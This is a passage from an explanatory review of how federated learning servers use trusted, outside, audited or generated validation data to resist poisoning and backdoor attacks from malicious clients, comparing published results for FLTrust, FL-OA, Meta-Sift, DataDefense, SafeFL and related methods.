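Label flipping did more harm when 30% of the clients were malicious than when 50% were, because the researchers chose a new group of malicious clients for each setting. The three clients in the smaller group happened to hold 64% of all the circles, while the five in the larger group held only 21%. The share of malicious clients can therefore be a poor guide to the strength of an attack when data are spread unevenly among clients.

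FLTrust suppressed every attack that had succeeded, except when all the clients were malicious and there were no honest updates to weight more heavily. It did so without excluding any client. Trust scores were positive in every round, averaging about 0.4 for honest clients and between 0.16 and 0.29 for malicious ones. With half the clients planting the backdoor, their share of the total weight fell from 50% to 27%, while the attack's success fell almost eightfold. Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that rescaling the updates also mattered. The backdoor's success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, so FLTrust may only have slowed it.

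These results do not show how much of the protection came from the clean data. FLTrust differs from FedAvg in several ways, and one of them, rescaling updates, can be done without clean data, for instance by using the median length of the clients' updates. Separating the effect of the clean data from that of rescaling would require comparing FLTrust with such a rule, or with other robust rules, which Perifanis and Pavlidis leave for future work.

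The finding that FLTrust did not reduce accuracy is also weaker than it looks, because it was measured on drawings from the central stage. With no attack, the model scored about 97.6% on them under both rules. The starting model had scored 97.66%, so a server that ignored every client would have done just as well. The federated stage was meant to adapt the model to the clients, and plain averaging had raised accuracy on their training data from 90.3% to 91.5%. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not report this figure for FLTrust, so how well FLTrust adapts the model is unknown.

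They acknowledge several other limits. They ran each setting once, and no attacker scaled its updates or adapted to the defence. Because the random split changed, the starting model had already trained on 79.8% of the evaluation drawings. This matters more for the absolute accuracies than for the comparison between the two rules, since both faced the same evaluation set. The root set also came from the same distribution as the evaluation set, which favours the defence.

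### When will a pretraining split match later clients?

In this experiment, the root set and the clients' drawings came from the same game and had the same ten labels. They did not match exactly, because Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients drawings that were difficult for the starting model. But the match was much closer than it would be in the live session they planned for the summer school, where participants would draw on their own devices with no time limit. Perifanis and Pavlidis expected the width and position of those strokes to differ from the game's, even after converting the drawings to the same format. They reported no measurements from the session, so how well a root set from the game would work for judging such clients remains untested.

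A pretraining split is most likely to match the clients' data when the federated stage continues the same task soon afterwards, with similar users, devices and labels. For example, a company might train a model on data from volunteers and then extend the training to its other customers. The match is likely to be poor when the operator chose federated learning to reach data it lacked centrally, such as a new language or images from a new type of scanner. The retained data then represent what the model has already learned, while the useful updates come from client data that differ from them.

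An operator can get a first indication of whether its data resemble the clients' by asking clients how well the starting model performs on their data. In the experiment, the model scored 97.7% on the central stage's drawings and 90.3% on the clients'. But malicious clients can lie about this figure, and similar accuracies would not prove that the data are alike.

An operator that uses retained data also relies on whoever originally labelled them. In Quick, Draw!, one drawing labelled as a triangle is a single diagonal stroke, and one labelled as a line includes a circle. The root set was clean in the sense that no attacker had altered it, but its labels came from the same game. Any systematic mistake in such labels affects both the starting model and the data used to judge its updates, so comparing the two will not reveal it.

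### How far do published results carry over to deployment?

The source of the trusted set is one of several ways an experiment can be easier than deployment. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six common weaknesses in their tests. The table checks the FLTrust and Federated Art Chase experiments for the same six weaknesses.

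| Weakness | Share of the 50 papers | Cao and colleagues | Perifanis and Pavlidis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy data, especially MNIST alone | about 30% | Avoided, with harder datasets as well as MNIST | Present, with one set of simple drawings |
| Clients with identically distributed data | about 50% | Avoided in most tests | Avoided |
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% | Present, with one local step per round | Avoided |
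| No test on a very large population of devices | 76% | Present, with 30 to 100 clients | Present, with 10 clients |
| Only simple attacks | about 40% | Avoided, with an adaptive attack | Present |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Present | Present |

The second row makes FLTrust look better than it should. For most of the datasets, Cao and colleagues used the same uneven split as in their MNIST test above, with about half of each class going to one group of clients. *Decoding FL Defenses* examined this split on CIFAR-10 and found that every client received nearly the same number of images and at least some of every class. Real clients vary much more in both respects. With this split, a root dataset that covers all the classes will resemble every client's data to some extent, which makes honest updates easier to recognise.

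Khan and colleagues then retested three defences to see how much these choices mattered. With 20% of the clients malicious, an attack optimised against the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST under FedAvg, but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates do not fit their earlier updates, caught every malicious client on MNIST but none on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with natural differences between clients.

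None of the three uses a trusted set. Khan and colleagues chose them partly because a server may not have clean data in practice, so their results are only indirect evidence about FLTrust and similar rules. Their list of six weaknesses also omits the source of the server's data. A paper could avoid all six and still draw its trusted set from the clients' pool, so an operator should check separately where that set came from.

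Experiments can also exaggerate the danger. An attacker could plausibly compromise a fifth of a few dozen clients, but doing the same to a million phones would be very expensive. When Khan and colleagues simulated a very large population with a small malicious share, the untargeted attack had no effect even on plain averaging. A trusted set may therefore give the operator of a large phone network less added protection against untargeted attacks than the small experiments suggest. The retests did not cover backdoors.

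## Can public or third-party data be trusted?

An operator with no suitable validation data of its own can download or license a dataset and use it to judge the clients' updates, or send the updates to an outside auditor that holds such data. Both options save the work of collecting data, but the operator then depends on other people to keep the data clean.

### Downloading or licensing a dataset

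A public dataset costs little and usually comes with labels. *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023), which describes a federated system with several auditors, calls using a public validation dataset a well-adopted idea. However, even a clean public dataset may not resemble the clients' data, and an attacker can download it too.

A licence may give the operator someone to hold responsible for errors in the data, but it does not help the operator find them. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) counts data bought from vendors as untrusted, along with data scraped from the internet. If a file's cryptographic hash matches the one the publisher posted, nobody has altered the file since its release, but it may have been contaminated before that.

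### Leaving the data with an auditor

Some owners of good data cannot or will not share it, but an auditor can keep such data and return only its assessment of each update. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, credit this arrangement to an earlier system, FL-Auditor, in which a third party with a root dataset reviewed the updates for the server. FL-OA keeps it but changes how clients train and how the auditor compares updates.

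1. The server sends the global model to the selected clients and to the auditor.
2. The clients train on their own data and send their updates to the server. The auditor trains on its root dataset and keeps the resulting reference update.
3. The server forwards all the client updates to the auditor. The auditor scores each one against the reference, rescales it to the reference's length, and returns the scores and the rescaled updates.
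4. The server averages the rescaled updates, using the scores as weights.

| Party | Clients' data | Client updates | Root dataset | Reference update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client | Its own | Its own | No | No |
| Server | No | All | No | Only its length |
| Auditor | No | All | Yes | Yes |

The server must trust the auditor to score the updates honestly and to hold clean data, which the server cannot inspect. The clients must trust a second organisation with their updates. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from these updates, but they leave protection against this to future work.

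Zhang and colleagues assume the auditor is honest because the law and its reputation will constrain it. They acknowledge that an auditor working with malicious clients could raise those clients' scores and lower everyone else's. They suggest averaging the scores of several independent auditors, but this gives limited protection. Suppose two honest auditors give every honest client 0.4 and every malicious client 0, while a third, dishonest auditor gives honest clients 0 and malicious clients 1. The average is then 0.27 for an honest client and 0.33 for a malicious one, so one dishonest auditor out of three is enough to put the malicious clients ahead. The median would still be 0.4 for an honest client and 0 for a malicious one. Adding auditors also means sharing every client's update with more parties.

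The auditor could instead send its reference update to the server, which would do the scoring. The clients' updates would stay with the server, but the auditor's data would face the same risk of reconstruction that the clients' data already face.

### What FL-OA adds

FL-OA's clients train with a modified procedure meant to make honest updates more alike. At each step, a client also computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher and mixes it with the ordinary gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions of the loss. A correction term offsets the client's tendency to drift away from the global model.

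The auditor then compares only part of each update. For each parameter, let u be the client's value and m the median of |u| over the clients. The auditor computes

importance = |u| + | |u| − m | / (m + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It keeps the 30% of parameters with the highest importance and calculates the cosine between this part of the update and the reference. As in FLTrust, negative cosines become zero. The purpose is to concentrate on large or unusual changes, because cosines over millions of parameters can blur the difference between honest and malicious updates.

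Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients and selected 20 per round for 500 rounds. The entries below give test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with their most uneven Dirichlet split (a standard way of giving clients random mixes of classes). In the attacks, half the clients were malicious and either sent random noise (Gaussian), restricted their changes to selected parameters (Neurotoxin), or reversed the signs of half their parameters (Focused-Flip).

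| Rule | No attack | Gaussian | Neurotoxin | Focused-Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 74.0 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| FL-Auditor | 74.0 | 33.8 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| FL-OA | 79.5 | 63.0 | 72.1 | 68.0 |

FLTrust and FL-Auditor performed almost identically, so moving the root dataset to a third party made little difference to robustness. FL-OA did better, but partly because its clients train differently. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it beat FLTrust by 17 points when the data was evenly mixed and there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues caution against using these accuracies to directly compare the strength of the defences.

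A fairer test kept FL-OA's training and replaced the audit with plain averaging. Under the Focused-Flip attack on the same uneven split, the audit raised accuracy from 55.4% to 68.0% with 50% malicious clients, and from 15.7% to 61.0% with 70%. The audit therefore helps considerably against these attacks, but none of them was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the rule could try to make the selected 30% of parameters look right and hide small harmful changes in the rest, which the server still includes in the average.

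As with FLTrust, the trusted set in these tests came from the same pool as the clients' data. Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into 101 parts and gave one to the auditor. In one CIFAR-10 split, the auditor had 382 images, 79% of them from a single class.

Auditing also takes time. Each update was about 42 MB, so sending 30 to the auditor added about 1.25 GB of traffic per round. A round took 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for FLTrust, which adds up to about 29 extra hours over 500 rounds. Some of this traffic is unnecessary, because the server already has the updates and could rescale them itself if the auditor returned only the scores and the length of its reference.

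### How an outside dataset becomes contaminated

The simplest problem is honest error, which occurs when labellers make mistakes or the publisher defines a category differently from the operator. An attacker can also contribute bad examples to a public collection or post them where a web crawler will find them. An insider at the publisher, the auditor or the operator can alter the data after someone else has checked it.

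Clean-label backdoors are harder to notice than ordinary ones. A careful reviewer may spot the wrong label on an ordinary backdoor image, but in a clean-label backdoor the attacker keeps the label correct and changes the pixels so slightly that the image still looks normal.

Under FLTrust, the server leaves its own update out of the average, so contaminated root data do not enter the global model directly, but they can still change which clients the server favours. If the root dataset contains images with a trigger and the attacker's label, the server's update will point partly towards the backdoor, and a malicious client planting the same backdoor will get a higher trust score. An attacker who controls no clients can still use wrong labels in the root dataset to lower the trust scores of honest clients.

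Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may not be robust if its root dataset is poisoned, for instance because it was collected from the internet or an insider tampered with it. They did not measure how much poisoned root data FLTrust can tolerate. They advise the operator to collect a small clean dataset itself, but this does not help an operator that uses outside data because it cannot collect its own.

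### How wrong labels change the scores

The pattern of errors matters as much as their number, as the following example shows. Suppose a server scores clients' models by accuracy on 100 images, ten from each of ten classes. An honest model classifies 90% of every class correctly. A malicious model does equally well on nine classes but labels every dog a cat. Assume that the honest model never mistakes a dog for a cat.

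| Labels in the trusted set | Expected score, honest model | Expected score, malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90 | 81 |
| Ten wrong, spread at random | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| Five of the ten dogs labelled "cat" | 85.5 | 86 |

Random label errors lower both scores and narrow the gap slightly. They multiply the gap between any two models by 1 − qK/(K − 1), where q is the share of wrong labels and K is the number of classes. Here that factor is 0.89. The models keep the same ranking, but a fixed cut-off of 85 would now reject the honest one. A relative cut-off avoids this problem, and *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* uses one that rejects a model if its accuracy is more than two standard deviations below the previous mean.

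The five mislabelled dogs put the malicious model ahead of the honest one. The honest model loses 4.5 points because it classifies those dogs correctly, and the malicious model gains 5 because its error matches the wrong labels. Backdoors need even less contamination because they leave ordinary accuracy intact. A single image with the trigger and the attacker's label may be enough to put the malicious model ahead.

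FLTrust compares the directions of updates instead of accuracies, but wrong labels can affect it strongly too. In ordinary classifier training, an example influences the update more when the model's prediction is further from its label. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, a correctly labelled example pushes that class's score up with strength 0.05, and a mislabelled one pushes it down with strength 0.95. With five wrong labels in 100, the two effects cancel, because 95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95. This calculation treats all examples as alike, and in a real network errors in different classes would partly point in different directions. It still suggests that a few wrong labels matter more as the model becomes more accurate.

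### What contamination does in practice

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on five defences that use a supposedly clean set. These defences look for poisoned examples or backdoored models, remove backdoors, or train models despite wrong labels. None is a federated aggregation rule.

| Defence and measure | Poisoned examples added | Result with a clean set | Result after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
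| Frequency Detector, poisoned examples found | 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, detection of backdoored models (50 is guessing) | 10 in 1,000 | 99.9 | 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse, backdoor success after removal | 30 in 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, backdoor success after removal | 8 in 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, accuracy despite wrong labels | 20 in 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

One bad image made the first defence useless, while MW-Net, with a fifth of its set mislabelled, still beat the 70.0% accuracy of training without a defence. How much bad data a method can tolerate therefore depends heavily on how it uses the data and on the kind of poison. The results give no specific limit for FLTrust, but they are a good reason not to assume that a 99% clean set is safe.

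### Checking a doubtful set

An operator that already has a reasonably good model can use it to screen each new batch of data. In *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain*, auditors test the starting model on batches that clients contribute, and reject any batch on which its accuracy is much lower than on the existing public set. This should catch a badly mislabelled batch, but not a few wrong labels. If the model is 90% accurate, its score on 100 clean images varies by about three points from chance alone, and five wrong labels lower it by only 4.5 points. The check can also reject correct data from a group that the model handles badly.

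Human inspection catches some of what this test misses. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies to examine 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each set contained 100 poisoned images, made with a different attack. The inspectors caught 91.7% of the images with only a changed label, 89.2% of those with a changed label and altered pixels, and less than 14% of those with only altered pixels. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

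At those rates, inspection would reduce a 10% share of ordinary backdoor images to about 1.3%, still more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. For attacks that change only pixels, the share would barely fall, to about 9.5%. The test used small, low-resolution images, so inspectors might do better with larger ones.

Existing automatic methods for selecting clean data were also unreliable. Zeng and colleagues tried five that rank examples by how unusual they look and keep the most typical. Against a clean-label backdoor called Narcissus, random selection from the attacked class would have been 90% clean, but all 100 images that one method selected from that class were poisoned. That method compared images with typical examples reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data.

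### Searching for a clean subset

Meta-Sift, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in response, looks for a small clean subset and does not try to identify every bad example. It relies on the fact that a model trained on clean data usually predicts poisoned labels badly. Suppose a dataset contains normal dogs labelled "dog" and a few dogs with a coloured patch labelled "cat". A model trained on the normal images will call the patched ones dogs, so its loss on them will be high. Leaving out a few normal images would produce a much lower loss. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split that makes the loss on the left-out part as high as possible:

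choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z) over the examples z outside B

where θ(B) is the model trained on B and L is the loss. B must contain equal numbers of each class and at least a share 1 − ε of the data, where ε is an upper limit on the poisoned share. Zeng and colleagues assume that fewer than half the examples are poisoned.

Trying every split is impossible, so the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. It first trains a model for one pass over all the data. A second, very small network then converts each example's loss into a weight, and the algorithm adjusts this network to raise the loss on the examples with low weights. It repeats the process with different random seeds, adds small random changes to the examples, and combines the resulting weights. The operator then takes the highest-weighted examples from each class.

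Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on four datasets under twelve attack settings. They report that it selected only clean examples under a wide range of attacks, and that existing defences worked about as well with the selected sets as with randomly chosen clean data, or better. Meta-Sift did much better than the other methods, but it depends on a trained model being able to distinguish poisoned data from clean data. An attacker who knows the method may be able to make the two harder to distinguish. Like an outlier filter, Meta-Sift may also discard rare but correct examples. If a publisher mislabels most of a class in the same way, Meta-Sift cannot determine which labels are right.

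### Using a partly verified set

DataDefense, from Purohit, Das and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Defense against Edge-case Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, keeps the poisoned examples and uses them as evidence. The server starts with a mostly unverified set in which it knows only a few examples to be clean. During training, it learns which of the others are poisoned and which clients to trust:

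1. A detector network ranks the examples by how likely they are to be poisoned. The server marks a fixed share β of them, from the top of the ranking, as poisoned and the rest as clean.
2. For each client's model, the server measures the average loss on the examples marked clean, the average loss on those marked poisoned, and the distance from the global model. A small scoring function turns these three numbers into the client's weight.
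3. After averaging, the server adjusts the scoring function so that the global model gives the labels of the clean examples and avoids those of the poisoned ones.
4. It also adjusts the detector. An example looks more suspicious if the global model disagrees with its label.

The detector and the client weights can correct each other over time. In one backdoor test, the detector found only 11 of 100 poisoned examples in the first round but found more as training went on. The process can fail if the global model has already learned the backdoor, because its predictions will then match the poisoned labels. The known clean examples help training start well, which makes this failure less likely.

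Purohit and colleagues tested DataDefense using 500 examples, of which 100 were poisoned and 100 were known to be clean. One malicious client appeared in every tenth round. With a coloured patch as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 97.5% of the time with no defence, 11.7% with the best of nine other defences, and 2.0% with DataDefense. In a harder test, attackers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and the corresponding rates were 65.8%, 27.9% and 15.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.5 percentage points in both tests. The nine other defences did not include FLTrust.

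The DataDefense experiments also tested mistakes in the part of the set that the server believed to be clean. With 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% of those examples wrongly marked, the patch attack succeeded 3.1%, 4.1%, 3.1% and 2.0% of the time. These rates correspond to between four and eight of the 196 test images and show no trend. This is direct evidence that a federated defence can tolerate some contamination, but the finding does not carry over to FLTrust, because DataDefense uses the known clean examples mainly to start and steady its detector, whereas FLTrust calculates its reference update from the whole root dataset.

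The larger limitation is that DataDefense needs examples of the attack. Purohit and colleagues took the 100 poisoned examples from the same collection that the malicious clients used, which in effect gave the server examples of the actual attack in advance. They suggest that an operator could anticipate likely attacks and have annotators create examples, but they leave the case where these differ from the attacker's to future work. The operator must also choose β. When the true share of poisoned examples was 20%, setting β to 30% raised the attack's success from 2.0% to 11.2%. Purohit and colleagues recommend trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest attack success, but an operator can measure that only for attacks it knows about.

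### Giving some data more trust than others

An operator may have a few examples it collected itself and many more from outside sources. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing a root dataset into subsets with different levels of trust and giving the more trusted subsets greater influence. They did not test the idea or give a formula for it.

The operator could calculate one reference update from its own data and another from the public data, then combine the resulting trust scores with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. Suppose an honest client's update has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with both references, while an attacker who has poisoned the public data submits an update with a similarity of 1 with the public reference and 0 with the operator's. The honest client scores 0.3 and the attacker 0.2. With the public data alone, they would have scored 0.3 and 1.

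The malicious client still has two-thirds of the honest client's weight. Scoring each client by the lower of its two cosines would reduce the malicious client's weight to zero, but anyone who poisoned the public data could then block honest clients by making that reference point away from their updates.

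## Can the server generate its validation data?

A server with little or no clean data can use a generative model to produce some, instead of collecting and labelling each example. However, the generator has to learn from some source of information, and anyone who can tamper with that source can corrupt the generated data.

| Source of the generator's information | What the server has to trust | Can malicious clients influence it? |
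|---|---|---|
| A model pretrained elsewhere | The model's publisher and training data | No |
| A few real samples | Those samples | No, unless they supplied the samples |
| The federation's own models | The honesty of most clients | Yes |

### Images from an outside model

*Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (Morafah, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested images from Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, as validation data. The paper's system, ClipFL, looks for clients with badly labelled data.

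1. For 80 rounds, the server picks ten of the 100 clients and measures the accuracy of each one's model on a validation set. It averages the five most accurate models and gives each of the other five clients a mark.
2. It permanently removes the half of the clients with the most marks.
3. It trains with the remaining clients for another 40 rounds, using ordinary averaging.

Half the clients had random label errors in either 50% or 80% of their examples. The real validation set had 5,000 images from the same collection as the clients' data. The generated set had 10,000 images, with equal numbers of each class. The entries below give the final model's accuracy in per cent at the 80% error rate.

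| Clients' data | FedAvg alone | ClipFL, real images | ClipFL, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly mixed | 42.2 | 59.1 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 34.6 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100, evenly mixed | 31.7 | 41.2 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 31.4 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

The generated images worked almost as well as the real ones. They did worse in all eight settings, by 0.26 to 0.65 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The gap was always larger on CIFAR-100 than in the matching CIFAR-10 test. The comparison used twice as many generated images as real ones, so it does not show how the two sources compare at equal size.

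The test conditions favoured generated data. CIFAR images show everyday things such as dogs and trucks, which an image generator trained on web pictures can draw. It would be much worse at producing scans from a new type of medical device. The test also included no malicious clients. Random label errors lower a model's accuracy on every class, and ClipFL only has to rank the models. A client planting a backdoor, however, could rank among the best unless the generated images happened to contain the trigger.

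Even with real validation images, ClipFL rejected many honest clients when the clients' data were uneven. On CIFAR-10 with the lower error rate, only 72% of the clients it removed had wrong labels, so it expelled 14 of the 50 clients with clean data. Morafah and colleagues report only the final accuracy for generated images, so it is unclear whether those caused more false rejections.

The main advantage of an outside model is that malicious clients cannot change it. The operator must instead trust the model's publisher, as it does with a downloaded dataset. A tampered generator could add a trigger to every image of one class, and ClipFL's experiments did not include a corrupted generator. CLIP-Fed (2025) also relies on an outside model, a vision-language model that learns from images paired with text.

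### Expanding a few real records

An operator with some clean data can use a generator to enlarge it. GuardFed, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, does this for tables of personal records. The server holds real records equal to 1% of the training data and generates another 4% with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates each column of a table and the relationships between columns. With columns for age and income, it works like this:

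1. Replace each value with its percentile. Someone older than 70% of the sample gets 0.70 for age.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching point on a standard bell curve, which for 0.70 is 0.52. Every column now has the same shape.
3. Measure how strongly each pair of columns varies together.
4. Draw new rows at random from a joint bell curve with the same relationships. One row might have 1.0 for age and 0.8 for income.
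5. Reverse the conversion. On the bell curve, 1.0 is the 84th percentile and 0.8 the 79th, so the new person gets the age at the 84th percentile of the real sample and the income at the 79th.

GuardFed uses the enlarged set to judge fairness as well as accuracy, because an attacker may want the model to treat men and women differently. The server first trains a reference model on the set. It weights each record by P(a)P(y)/P(a, y), where a is the person's group and y the label, so that group and label become unrelated. Suppose 50% of the people are women, 25% have high incomes, and 5% are both. Each high-earning woman's record gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.25/0.05 = 2.5, and each high-earning man's gets 0.625.

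The server then gives client i the score

Trustᵢ = max(0, cᵢ) · exp(−τ · Fairᵢ)

where max(0, cᵢ) is the clipped cosine that FLTrust also uses. Fairᵢ is the gap between the two groups in how often the client's model recognises a true positive, such as a person who really has a high income. The setting τ determines how heavily the server penalises unfairness. Clients that score above a threshold count equally in the average, and the server ignores the rest.

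Li and colleagues tested GuardFed on two datasets, COMPAS (reoffending) and Adult (income), with uneven data across clients. Each round used 20 of 100 clients, and 20% were malicious. In the attack below, some malicious clients swapped the groups in their data while others sent updates designed to reduce accuracy. Accuracy is in per cent, and the gap is the difference in true positive rate between groups.

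| Rule | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | Adult accuracy | Adult gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 54.6 | 0.034 | 78.3 | 0.025 |
| Median | 65.3 | 0.258 | 82.1 | 0.018 |
| FLTrust | 63.2 | 0.217 | 81.7 | 0.220 |
| GuardFed | 65.8 | 0.055 | 82.6 | 0.015 |

FedAvg's small fairness gaps are misleading, because a model that does badly for everyone can look fair. GuardFed was only slightly more accurate than the median, which uses no clean data, and their fairness gaps on Adult were similar. GuardFed's clearest advantage was fairness on COMPAS. That advantage may come from scoring fairness, which neither the median nor FLTrust does, rather than from the generated records.

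Li and colleagues also increased the server's data from 1%, all of it real, to 10%, and both accuracy and fairness improved. They did not compare 5% real data with 1% real and 4% generated data, which would show how well generated records substitute for real ones. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points with up to half the clients malicious.

The fairness penalty can make the server reject honest clients. At τ = 50, a gap of only 0.1 reduces a client's score to less than 1% of its original value. Under the attack above, the Adult model failed at this setting, probably because too few honest clients passed the threshold.

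GuardFed reduces the amount of clean data the operator must collect, but the operator still needs some. If the original sample contains poisoned records, the copula will learn from them too.

### Examples reconstructed from the global model

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang et al., 2025) presents SafeFL, a system designed to work without any clean data. SafeFL uses the changes in the global model during early training, which carry information about the clients' data.

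1. In each of the first 25 rounds, the server groups similar client models with a clustering algorithm, averages the largest group and saves the resulting global model.
2. After round 25, it creates 100 artificial examples with artificial labels. It picks an early saved model, trains it on these examples for 15 steps and compares the result with the model saved 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the examples and labels to bring the two closer, and repeats this 5,000 times.
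3. In later rounds, it measures every client model's loss on the artificial examples. The version called SafeFL-CL groups similar losses and averages the models in the largest group. SafeFL-ML instead keeps the models with losses no higher than the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses.

In symbols, the second step looks for examples X and labels Y that minimise

‖ŵ − w^(α+15)‖²

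where w^(α+15) is the model saved in round α + 15, and ŵ is the model the server gets by training the one from round α on X and Y. The examples need not resemble real images. They only have to produce different losses for honest and malicious models.

Dou and colleagues used five image datasets. By default, 30% of the clients were malicious and attacked in every round. The table shows the share of clients that each method classified correctly on CIFAR-10. A method that labeled every client benign would score 0.70.

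| Attack | FLTrust | Best of six other detectors | SafeFL-CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the trimmed mean | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor with scaled updates | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor split among clients | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

On these figures, the artificial set did better than FLTrust's trusted set of real data. But FLTrust weights clients instead of classifying them, so a malicious client with a tiny positive weight counts as a miss. In the final models, which allow a fairer comparison, the scaled backdoor succeeded on 45% of the targeted images under FLTrust and 3% under SafeFL-CL. Cao and colleagues measured only 2% for FLTrust with fewer malicious clients, which suggests that its result depends heavily on the set-up.

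A more serious doubt is that the detection accuracy reported for SafeFL-ML is higher than its published rule allows. The rule rejects every model with a loss above the median, which means rejecting about half the clients. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, at least 20 of the rejected clients would be honest, so the accuracy could not exceed 0.80. With no attack, it would be about 0.50. Dou and colleagues report 0.90 under the trimmed-mean attack and 0.94 with no attack. They either used a different rule in their experiments or measured accuracy differently, so SafeFL-CL's near-perfect scores also need independent confirmation.

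Dou and colleagues acknowledge that storing a series of models and reconstructing data from them may also reveal information about the clients' private data. They suggest that clients add random noise to their models before sending them. At the noise level they highlight, the noise lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.70 when there was no attack, but they report that SafeFL's accuracy stayed close to the noise-free figure.

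### Generators trained by the clients

In *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026), the clients train the generator. Each client splits its model into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns features into a label. The client keeps the extractor private and instead sends the server a small generator that imitates the extractor's output for each class.

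The generator uses flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into realistic features in small steps. During training, the client takes a real feature list h₁ and a list of random numbers h₀, and picks a point between them:

hₜ = t·h₁ + (1 − t)·h₀ + a little noise, with t between 0 and 1

The generator takes this point, t and the label as input and learns to predict the direction h₁ − h₀. To produce new features, it starts from noise and follows its predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

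The server combines the clients' generators into a global one, uses it to produce labelled features and runs each client's classifier on them. Each client gets an accuracy score and an outlier score, which measures how far its predicted probabilities differ from those of other clients. The server rejects clients whose accuracy is too low or whose outlier score is unusually high, then weights the rest by accuracy. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods under several attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10.

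In this threat model, a malicious client can alter both the classifier and the generator before sending them, so it can tamper with the features that the server uses to judge it. The private extractors could also cause honest clients to fail the server's check. Two extractors can represent the same dog with different numbers, so a good classifier may do badly on features that imitate another client's extractor. Sharing the global classifier should bring the representations closer together, but may not make them identical.

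### What if the early rounds are already poisoned?

Data generated from poisoned models can be poisoned too. In SafeFL, this would happen if malicious clients formed the largest group in the first 25 rounds, which they could do without being a majority. Suppose four of ten clients are malicious and send nearly identical models, while differences in their data split the six honest clients into two groups of three. The malicious clients then form the largest group, so the saved models follow the attackers' direction and the artificial examples reproduce it. Malicious models will tend to have a lower loss on these examples than honest models. Because SafeFL builds the validation set only once, the error would remain for the other 1,475 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

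Random sampling of clients adds to the risk. By Maric and Abbas's figure, malicious clients make up at least half the sample in 3.3% of rounds. At that rate, the chance of at least one such round in the first 25 is about 57%. One such round would not necessarily spoil the validation set, because the examples have to match many pairs of saved models.

The closest experimental evidence is a test in which Dou and colleagues changed only the clustering algorithm used in the early rounds. The entries show SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the original algorithm (k-means) and an alternative (mean-shift).

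| Attack | K-means in early rounds | Mean-shift in early rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Built for the trimmed mean | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Backdoor with scaled updates | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Backdoor split among clients | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.79 |

With mean-shift, detection of the split backdoor was barely better than flagging no clients. Later detection therefore depends heavily on how well the server filters the early models. The test does not separate the effect of admitting malicious clients from that of excluding honest ones, so it does not establish how poisoning causes the damage. In SafeFL's favour, k-means still worked when 40% of clients were malicious, and when each client had only three classes of images.

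Wang and colleagues criticise earlier systems in which the global model guides the generator, because these systems may fail if attackers poison the first rounds. FedFG's global generator has a similar weakness. Unless the server starts with a trained generator, it has no reliable features for checking the first generators it receives. If it accepts poisoned ones, they will help determine which clients pass the next check.

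Systems that learn from the federation's own models therefore need mostly honest clients instead of clean data. They lose the main advantage of an independent trusted set, which can work even when honest clients are outnumbered. Dou and colleagues did not test proportions of malicious clients above 40%, which they consider impractical for an attacker.

### Rare cases and wrong labels

A generator can produce any number of examples and still miss a group that was absent from its source. Suppose a server has 60 real records and 1% of the population has a certain occupation. The chance that none of the 60 people has it is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The copula can only return values that appear in the real sample, so generating thousands of records would not add the occupation. An attack on that group could then go unnoticed, and the server could reject an honest client whose data come mostly from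 it.

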